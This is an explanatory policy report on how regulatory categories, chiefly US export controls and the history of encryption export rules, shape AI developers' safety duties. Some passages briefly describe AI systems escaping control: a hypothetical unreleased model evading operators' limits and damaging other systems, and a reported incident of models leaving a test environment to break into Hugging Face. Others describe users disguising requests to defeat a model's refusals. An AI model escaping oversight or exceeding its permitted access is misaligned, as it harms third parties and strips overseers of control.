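# How the legal category given to AI models shapes their safety obligations

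## What a legal category decides

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote line by line. Legislators wrote most of the law that could govern such a model before it existed, with things like machine tools, books, ladders, pacemakers and power stations in mind. Before a regulator or a court can work out what a developer owes, somebody has to decide what kind of thing the model is in law, which is called its regulatory category. The category determines which rules apply, which agency enforces them and what remedy an injured person has. In the United States, the candidates include export item, speech, product, medical device and critical infrastructure. In 2025, California and New York added another category with statutes specifically about the most capable models.

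The legal category given to an AI model can matter more than any fact about the software. *AI is Like…*, LawAI's review of the comparisons that people draw for AI, describes such terms as a legal "sorter" and gives the example of chatbots that make false statements. US law shields online services from liability for content that their users supply. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the company behind it may get some of that protection, but if the court sees the same chatbot as a producer of content, the company is responsible for the output. Export law gave a starker example in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing two of its models to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the company concluded it had to switch both models off for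 everyone.

### Five questions to ask of any category

Five questions are enough to analyze a legal category: which act triggers it, who owes the duty, what that person must do, whether the duty applies before or after harm, and what happens after a breach.

The trigger is the act that brings the duties into force. It may be exporting a thing, selling it, claiming that it treats a disease, or an official's decision to designate it. Until someone performs that act, the duties do not apply, however dangerous the model is. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace many gaps in recent AI laws to the assumption, inherited from the regulation of consumer markets, that obligations begin when a product reaches the market. One bill before the US Congress that they examined provided for enforcement only once a company releases a system to outsiders, so a company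 that kept its most capable system in-house would face no enforcement.

It is less obvious who owes the duty for AI than for most goods, because several firms may be involved in supplying the product that causes harm. One company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a customer-service chatbot on it, and a third puts the chatbot in front of the public. If the duty falls on the third company, it may put better warnings on its website, but it cannot retrain the model.

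Safety obligations can include obtaining a licence, keeping records, running tests, publishing a plan, reporting an accident or repairing a defect. Some of these do not make the model any less dangerous. An export licence depends largely on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it, so an exporter can comply fully even if its model would help anyone in its home country build a weapon.

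*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares rules that constrain conduct in advance with lawsuits after an accident. It names four factors that decide between them: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each method costs to run. An example shows how inability to pay and escape from suit can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the danger for $200 million a year is worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion of assets can pay at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, or $25 million if there is an even chance that it escapes suit. A developer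 that considered only this legal exposure would not spend $200 million a year on the safeguard.

One reason to rely on lawsuits instead of regulation is that a developer usually understands its model better than any agency does, and an agency that knows little may demand the wrong precautions. Lawsuits can also cost less to administer, since courts hear cases only after something has gone wrong, while an agency must pay its inspectors every year.

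Finally, a company that breaches its obligations may lose its licence, be fined, have to recall its product, face a court order or pay damages to victims, and some statutes let only an agency bring the case. The same fault can therefore have very different consequences. In China, the internet regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist the provider of a generative model (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). In the United States, a successful product suit typically ends in a payment to the person who sued.

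### Three ways to use a model

A trained model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) are the entire working model. Both fit in files. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Copying one costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.

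The public normally uses a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may also include filters that catch dangerous requests or answers. So some of a developer's safeguards are refusal behaviors trained into the model's weights, and the others are software around the model, on the developer's own machines.

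Under hosted access the model stays on those machines. The customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The developer can log what the customer does, close the account, fix a weakness for all users overnight or switch the model off. This control has limits. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, points out that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can get code for a missile guidance system from the model's answers. Competitors can also use a larger model's answers to train a smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation.

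An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Users can run it without the developer's filters and logs, and can train it further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as irreversible and international, because copies spread across borders and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

Kwon and Casper define internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system is doing real work rather than still being built. They observe that companies often give their staff versions that comply with any request, and may let the system read private code, change experimental programs or start new training runs. Outsiders can learn about a model on sale from user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but they have no such information about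 a model in internal use unless the company chooses to disclose it.

A lawyer may classify each of these arrangements as a different act. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a foreign employee who works directly with weights probably receives a release of technology, but it would be a considerable stretch to say the same of a customer who receives an answer. Posting weights for anyone to download looks more like publishing than like either of these. The law may have no category for internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI statute covers it.

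### One model, four cases

Legal categories are easier to compare when they are applied to the same facts. Dunmore is a fictional company with headquarters in San Francisco, and its newest model is Dunmore 3. Dunmore 3 is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Statutes often define this class by the amount of computation used in training. The model writes software, answers advanced questions in biology and can work for hours with little supervision. Dunmore sells hosted access to it in ninety countries. Its customers include hospitals and a power company, but Dunmore advertises the model for general office and technical work and makes no medical claims.

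It is plausible to assume that a third of the engineers who handle the weights are foreign nationals. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 percent, though foreign birth is a looser measure than foreign nationality, since many of these people will have become citizens or permanent residents.

In the first case, the hosted attack, a paying customer abroad disguises a series of requests to get past the model's refusals, and uses the answers to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The customer never has a copy of the model. Dunmore was technically able to see and stop the requests, but did not recognise what they were for.

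The theft differs because Dunmore never agrees to the transaction. Intruders working for a foreign state copy the weights from its servers. *AI Security Priorities* warns that such a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The only duty that might have helped is a duty to guard the weights, and it would have had to bind Dunmore before the theft.

In the publication case, Dunmore deliberately posts the weights of Dunmore 3 on a public website under a permissive licence, for reasons that many researchers would applaud. Within a day, people in most countries have copies. Months later, one group retrains a copy to help with attacks on water systems. Dunmore has no contract with this group and no way to identify it.

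In the last case, a model escapes. Dunmore is using a successor model for its own research and has neither sold nor announced it. The model gets around its operators' limits, reaches the internet and badly damages other companies' systems before anyone can stop it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI models left the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Arnold and Llerena add that the researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and that one of the models was unreleased.

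Whether a developer must report an attack can depend on how the law defines a reportable incident. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report it to California. OpenAI did tell the public about the attack and, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* records, disclosed it to the European Commission's AI Office.

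### Why several categories can apply at once

Different acts trigger different legal categories, so a model can belong to several at once. When Dunmore sells hosted access to a foreign hospital, lawyers could argue that the same contract involves an export, a product, a medical device and a stream of protected text. Financial law has put single assets in several categories for years. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that US authorities treat digital assets such as Bitcoin as property for tax purposes, as commodities for the futures regulator, and as securities where they pass a particular test.

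Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not recommend following this example. They argue that lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap", in which each borrowed category captures part of what AI is, hides the rest and adds another layer of overlapping and often contradictory rules. They would rather treat certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. Their proposal concerns how to distribute power among institutions and does not settle whether Dunmore needed a licence. They also grant that reasoning by analogy is a normal and often successful way for policymakers to learn.

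Overlapping categories can also reduce risk. Shavell (1984) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly alone, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when a party may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. But the benefit depends on the categories having different weaknesses. If every category that fits Dunmore 3 applies only after a sale, none of them covers the escape, and adding another with the same condition would not help.

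### Tests for fit with catastrophic risk

LawAI's review sensibly points out that an analogy is more or less suitable for a purpose, rather than strictly right or wrong. The purpose here is to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, or of damage on the scale of billions of dollars or more, through misuse of a model or loss of control over it. Statutes define catastrophe differently. California's frontier law, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A category that works well for faulty advice or biased hiring may still do little about catastrophic risk, and six tests help show whether it does.

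1. Does the category act before harm? Damages cannot restore thousands of lives, and the arithmetic above shows why the prospect of paying them may not be enough to change what a developer does.

2. Does it reach internal use? The escape happens before any sale, export or publication, in the setting where Kwon and Casper expect the fewest safeguards and the widest permissions.

3. Does it bind the developer of a general-purpose model? Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise the EU's statute for sorting AI systems by their application and not by their capability, so that scrutiny tends to arrive after the important design choices. Dunmore did not design its model for attacks on water systems, and a rule that depends on what a model is for may pass it by.

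4. Does it demand evidence of safety? A form, a fee or a check on the customer's nationality is not evidence. Kwon and Casper offer two demanding comparisons: the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with access to monitoring data in real time, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

5. Does it survive in court? Developers and their customers can object that an agency has gone further than its statute allows, or that a ban on release is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids expression before it happens, which US courts rarely permit. This test pulls against the first one, because the earlier the government steps in, the less harm it can point to when a judge asks for its reasons.

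6. Does it still work once the weights are copied? Closing an account or repairing the hosted version has no effect on a file in someone else's hands. Some earlier precautions do travel with the copy. If Dunmore had removed the most dangerous biology from its training data, as the Singapore document's emphasis on careful curation would suggest, then the thief's copy and the published one would both lack it too, at least until somebody trained it back in.

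## How encryption went from munition to ordinary export

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep encryption software from leaving the country, although anyone with a modem could copy it. Such software turns a readable message into one that only the holder of the right key can read. It protects bank transfers and private letters, but it also defeats wiretaps. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely handled US encryption policy. A small commercial market existed then, but the most advanced techniques were secret.

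### Arms and dual-use goods

Encryption was on the US Munitions List, which covers items the government treats as weapons when they are exported. Until 1983, every export of a cryptographic product needed its own State Department licence. The Commerce Department ran a separate list for dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

The list a product was on mattered a good deal because it determined which department licensed the export. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse a licence because the export would be against the national interest, and the exporter could not challenge the decision in court. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and needed specific grounds for a refusal. It also had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere, and a judge could review its decision.

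The National Research Council's committee talked to senior officials and concluded that the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to help the government watch and influence the industry. Intelligence officials accepted that they could not prevent the spread in the long run. The controls gave the government a view of the industry because vendors that wanted to export had to explain their products to it.

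The State Department gradually gave up control of products that worried it less. By 1990, software that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering had moved to the Commerce list. Products made only for banking and money transactions could use encryption of any strength. A 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association limited mass-market software that kept messages secret to 40-bit keys. A companion limit of 512 bits applied to the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it most likely came from political compromise.

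### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

In June 1991 a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) appeared on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Its author, software engineer Philip Zimmermann, wanted ordinary people to be able to encrypt their messages. Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) reports that Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, and that he later heard he was the main target of a grand jury investigation. Danny Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, told the magazine how the government interpreted the rules: "The mere posting of encryption software is tantamount to exporting it."

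Exporting a munition without a licence was a felony. Zimmermann argued that other people had put the program on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without giving a reason. One of them, William Keane, stressed that the law had not changed and said anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

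Placing a file where a foreigner might download it could trigger the export rules, even with no sale, shipment or customer. By the time the case closed, PGP was available worldwide, and a conviction would not have undone its spread.

### What 40 bits were worth

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. An eavesdropper can try them all, and on average will find the right one halfway through.

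Two well-documented searches show roughly how fast people could test keys at the time. Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy* that he had tested about 100 billion keys an hour on some 250 idle machines at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was a graduate student. Eighteen months later the EFF built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that tested more than 88 billion keys a second. The table shows how long each setup would need to try every key.

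| Key length | Possible keys | At Goldberg's speed | At the EFF machine's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 82 years | 9.4 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.9 × 10^23 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

Goldberg found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours, after searching about a third of the possible keys. He decrypted the message, which read "This is why you should use a longer key," in response to a public challenge from RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption.

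RSA also set challenges for 56-bit keys, the length used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified communications. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the results. Volunteers who pooled thousands of computers over the internet needed about 90 days in 1997 and 39 days in early 1998. In July 1998 the EFF machine took 56 hours, after searching only a quarter of the keys. The EFF published the complete design as a printed book because posting it online might have been a crime under the same export rules.

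By 1998, a student with access to a university's computers could break 40-bit encryption, and a small charity could break 56-bit encryption. The legal limit had not changed while computing became cheaper. But even a machine a billion times faster than the EFF's would need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

### Spare keys and the 1996 order

The Clinton administration wanted strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Government agencies would hold a spare key to each chip and release it to investigators with legal authority. The chip found few buyers, but the idea continued in software under the names key escrow and key recovery. In 1995 the administration offered to move products with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if a copy of the key was "properly escrowed".

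The National Research Council published the report from its two-year study, which Congress had requested, the following year. According to Tech Monitor, the committee recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and raising that threshold as technology advanced. It also opposed any immediate, aggressive promotion of key escrow.

In November 1996 the president moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list, but on stricter terms than the move suggests. The accompanying Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), suspended the rule that the Commerce Department had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, on the ground that the facts could not be presented in court without exposing secrets. The order also gave the Justice Department, which had not previously voted on encryption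 export licences, a vote in the interagency bodies that reviewed them.

In the order, Clinton declared that the government must control encryption software "because of such software's functional capacity, rather than because of any possible informational value". The government was regulating a program for what it does when it runs, as it would regulate a machine, and not for the ideas a reader might find in the code. This distinction matters well beyond encryption, and courts applying free speech law in the 1990s disagreed about whether to accept it.

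The government loosened the remaining controls over about four years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration first eased the rules for products with key recovery and for banks. In 1998 it relaxed them for 56-bit products generally, and for stronger products going to insurers and foreign subsidiaries of US companies. It also backed away from key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to most users outside terrorist countries. The rules implementing this took effect in January 2000. That October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption items* removed a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

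### The rules today

Encryption is still on the Commerce list, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) run by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Encryption software is listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 5D002. BIS's *Key Length* states that the controls apply above 56 bits for ordinary keys and above 512 bits for RSA public keys. Practically all modern encryption is stronger than that. By default, according to BIS's *Encryption items*, software under this entry needs a licence for every country except Canada.

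Most exporters never apply for a license, because a standing permission called License Exception ENC covers them. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sorts products by sensitivity. Makers of ordinary products classify them themselves, start exporting at once and send in a yearly report. A mass-market product is then exempt from the special encryption controls. For more sensitive items, such as large-scale network equipment or source code that is not public, the exporter files a technical questionnaire and usually waits 30 days. It must also report sales of some of these items twice a year. A company can share encryption with its foreign employees for internal work without any review. The exception does not cover exports to the few countries under the strictest US controls or the release of source code to their nationals. An official at Fort Meade, Maryland, where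 the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the filings, so the government still uses the controls to watch the industry, as it did in the past.

Public source code is regulated most lightly. If a programmer posts encryption source code for anyone to read, the EAR do not apply to it, on one condition. If the code uses "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning methods that are secret or that no recognised standards body has approved, the programmer must email BIS the internet address or a copy. Posting a program like PGP in source form therefore requires an email at most, thirty years after the Zimmermann investigation. BIS's guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still describes the email as a condition for public source code in general, but the regulation requires it only for non-standard cryptography.

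### What exporters had to do, and what nobody had to do

Export controls on encryption have at various times required licences, weaker keys, escrowed keys, technical disclosures and sales reports, but they have never required the product to be secure.

In the 1990s, the State Department had one technical test. It sent the vendor some data and a key, and the vendor had to encrypt the data and return the result. This was to confirm that the product used the weak algorithm that had been approved. The vendor did not have to show that the rest of the program protected its user. The National Research Council's report cites a reviewer with no training in cryptography who examined eight popular US programs with built-in encryption. Using common programming tools, he opened the "protected" files of four of them in less than two hours. Today's yearly report is no more thorough. An exporter enters details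 such as the product's name, model number, manufacturer and ECCN, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the form (checked in August 2026).

In some ways the controls made products less secure even inside the United States, where people could legally use encryption of any strength. Netscape offered a strong version of its leading web browser in boxes in the United States and a weak version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was more convenient, so more Americans used the weak version. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Domestic customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother. Marketing and supporting separate versions cost vendors money, so they were tempted to sell everyone the version that was easiest to export.

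### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm from the export rules emerged in 2015. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two first agree on which encryption methods to use. To comply with the export rules, the designers of the web's security protocols had included "export-grade" options, which used public keys of no more than 512 bits. These keys are far weaker than their length suggests, because mathematical shortcuts can break them much faster than trying every possibility. After the rules changed, many websites left these options on so that they would still work with old software.

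In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website interferes with their opening messages so that a browser with a certain kind of bug accepts an export-grade key. The attacker can then break the key and read or change the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept the weak keys, as would 9.6 percent of the million most popular sites. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, noted that the vulnerable sites included those of the NSA, the White House and the tax authority.

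Later that year, a largely overlapping group described Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a browser bug. The server signed its half of the key exchange without including which option it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off a weak key as a normal one. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends on a prime number that many servers share, so an attacker could do that part once and reuse it. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on this preparatory computation for each of the two most common 512-bit primes, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable, and 92 percent of those used one of the two primes.

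These percentages measure how many sites were exposed, and neither study counts victims. The export rules were not the only cause, since no law required anyone to keep the weak options after 2000. After FREAK became known, the share of trusted servers at risk soon fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. Still, a limit that officials had agreed to in order to help US intelligence read foreign messages left US agencies' websites open to attack a generation later.

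### Why the government gave way

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the risks of restricting open models, gives the common explanation that the attempt to restrict strong encryption failed because code is so easy to copy. Some evidence supports this. By March 1996, a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download one.

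But the committee that reviewed the evidence in 1996 thought the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption abroad. Most foreign products were separate security tools, which people use less often than encryption built into a word processor or browser. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. Some of the foreign tools were also poor, and one British program accepted a one-character password. Even so, the committee could not say how much of the delay was due to the controls, because few people used encryption in the United States either. People could get around the controls by copying software, but that does not explain why the government gave them up when it did.

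Commercial interests explain more of the change. US information technology vendors made about half of their sales abroad, and the administration cited the importance of that market to the economy among its reasons for the 1996 move. The exceptions also came in an order that fits this explanation, first for banks, then for US subsidiaries and insurers, and finally for almost everyone. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report, the Commerce Department widened its 1999 proposal after criticism from companies, privacy groups and supporters of the internet.

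Lawsuits probably had a narrower effect. In the cases brought by Karn, Bernstein and Junger, judges disagreed over whether encryption code was speech, and the outcome usually depended on whether a court saw the code as expressive or functional. The government faced the most legal risk over source code that people wanted to publish, which current rules barely restrict. The lawsuits do less to explain why a company can now export an encrypted router so easily.

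### How far model weights resemble encryption

The comparison between model weights and encryption software rests on how easily both can be copied. The committee's 1996 description of encryption software largely fits model weights too: a disk that holds it looks like any other disk, copies are perfect and nearly free, and one copy abroad can be used to make any number of others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and that governments should control the hardware instead. This argument is persuasive for weights that are already public, but less so for hosted access, where the developer keeps the file. Encryption software of the 1990s ran on the user's own computer, so selling it meant handing over a copy.

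A second difference is whether a foreigner can recreate the technology from a description. An encryption algorithm is knowledge that can cross a border in a letter or in somebody's head, and a competent programmer can write a new program from it. Nobody can do that with a frontier model, because a paper that describes the training does not contain the weights. To reproduce them, a developer would have to pay for the training again. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and reports that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind them.

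That ought to make a control on weights stay effective for longer than the one on encryption did. But one of the two countries is China, whose companies publish some of their best models. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. A US control on weights can therefore delay foreign access to the best models, but not to capable ones. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to strengthen their defences.

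The largest difference is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a model can carry out an attack. The government's complaint about encryption was that it protected the wrong people too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The encryption rules themselves treat attack tools more strictly. License Exception ENC puts software that can break into networks in its more sensitive group and does not cover sales of it to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries.

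This also changes the effect of a weaker export version. A 40-bit key that the NSA could break could also be broken by thieves, so it exposed every honest person who relied on it. A model's abilities are easier to separate. If Dunmore, the fictional developer, removed the most dangerous biology from the version it sells abroad, a foreign customer who uses the model for office work would hardly notice. Hacking is harder to remove safely, because the same skill is used to find flaws whether the aim is to exploit them or repair them. A version without that skill would be worse at defending foreign hospitals and power companies.

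Finally, an encryption key's length is an unusually good number for regulators to put in a rule. Anyone can use it to calculate how much effort a brute-force search will take, and can check the answer by experiment, as Goldberg and the EFF did. Even so, the government settled on 40 bits without a clear basis, and the control list still sets its threshold at 56 bits, a length that the EFF broke in 1998. There is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error, and the testers had switched off the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

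## Models as dual-use export items

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern encryption exports, also cover AI models. They apply to nearly every commercial item that leaves the United States, including software and know-how sent over the internet, though most exports need no licence. Suppose Dunmore wants to keep a copy of Dunmore 3's weights in its own data centre in Singapore so that customers in Asia get faster answers. It must answer a series of questions to find out whether it needs a licence.

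### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

Dunmore first asks whether its weights are subject to the EAR. Section 734.3 covers items located in the United States, items of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that depend on controlled US parts or technology. Most published material falls outside the rules, but Dunmore has kept its weights private, so they are subject to the EAR.

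Dunmore then looks for the item's ECCN, its code on the control list. The first digit shows the broad field, and the letter after it shows the kind of item. In 5D002, the encryption entry, 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and D for software. The letter E stands for technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. An item that matches no entry is classed as EAR99, the residual category, and usually needs no licence.

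Whether an item needs a licence then depends on its destination. Each entry lists reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which country.

Dunmore must also consider who will receive the item and how they will use it, because some recipients and uses require a licence even for an EAR99 item. The best-known list of such recipients is the Entity List. The rules on weapons of mass destruction go further. According to *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they forbid US persons, including companies, from supporting the development, production or use of these weapons, even if no US item is involved.

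If Dunmore appears to need a licence based on the answers so far, it checks for an exception, such as the one that covers most encryption. If no exception fits, Dunmore applies to BIS for a licence.

### Exports inside the country

Under § 734.13, an export includes any transmission out of the United States, so uploading the weights to Singapore counts, as mailing a disk would. Paragraph (a)(2) also covers deemed exports, meaning releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees are not foreign persons under this rule.

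Section 734.15 defines a release as occurring when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen in San Francisco, the employer has exported it to India under the deemed-export rule. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly, so it matters a good deal whether the law classes model weights as technology or as a finished program.

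The exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending. For the Singapore copy, that is clearly Dunmore. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and $300,000, a figure that inflation adjustments had raised above $370,000 by 2025. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. As Just Security notes, civil liability is strict, so the government need not prove that the exporter meant to break the rules or was careless.

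### ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ECCN 4E091, the first export control entry written for model weights. The rule that created it, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mainly concerned advanced chips. BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce, while its architecture and supporting code are often public or easy to reconstruct. It also warned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

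The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A developer with 30,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need a little over three months to perform that many. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the computation used to collect and prepare data. BIS treated computation as a reasonable stand-in for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

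BIS excluded published weights from the control because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It also excluded closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, since an adversary could download the published model instead. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. This level would rise as open models improved. A company could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without coming under the control, if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. In this example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

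The exclusion for weaker closed models compared models by the amount of computation used to train them, so it might have exempted a closed model that was better than any published one if its developer had trained it more efficiently. BIS observed that closed developers' private algorithms let them get more out of the same computing resources.

The weights that the entry did cover needed an export licence for every destination. BIS would presumptively approve applications for recipients based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presumptively refuse the rest. A licence exception let companies based in those places send weights to one another, and store them securely in most other countries. Dunmore could have used the exception to store weights in its own secure data centre in Singapore, but it would have needed a licence to send the same weights to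 a Singaporean company, and BIS would presumptively have refused it.

The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. It placed no new limits on customers who used a model through an application or an API.

### Security conditions for stored weights

The licence exception set requirements for the facility that held the weights. It had to meet the US government's high-level security standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or an intrusion detection system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet people before they could enter without an escort, and had to reject anyone who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of China or another country under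 a US arms embargo.

Some conditions dealt with the weights directly. The operator had to store them on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to work out the data rate each connection needed for its proper purpose and cap the connection at that rate. If somebody could still copy the weights through a connection within six months, that connection had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For two terabytes of weights, this would apply to any connection allowed to send more than about 127 kilobytes a second.

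These conditions are far stricter than anything in the encryption rules and would make theft considerably harder. But they applied only to copies held abroad under the exception. Dunmore's original copy in San Francisco was not an export, so the entry did not require Dunmore to protect it in the same way.

BIS had classed weights as technology, so the deemed-export rule applied to them. A developer might then have needed a licence for each foreign engineer who handled the weights. BIS avoided this by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries. Dunmore's foreign engineers could have kept working, although a short-term visiting researcher might have needed a licence.

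### What covers weights now

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That month, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally ended the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. BIS stated that it had never enforced the old rule.

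Morrison Foerster confirm that the new rule removed ECCN 4E091. Neither the firm's list of the main changes nor BIS's summary includes a replacement entry for model weights. The weights of a general-purpose model are therefore most likely EAR99 items, which need no licence for most destinations, though restrictions on embargoed countries, listed recipients and weapons-related uses still apply. The weights of a specialised model trained to help make a controlled item might fall under the entry for that item's technology.

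BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without changing the list. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the agency's growing use of such letters, including one that Nvidia received in 2025 about selling certain products to China. *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the order that BIS sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026, which raised the question of whether access to a hosted model is an export.

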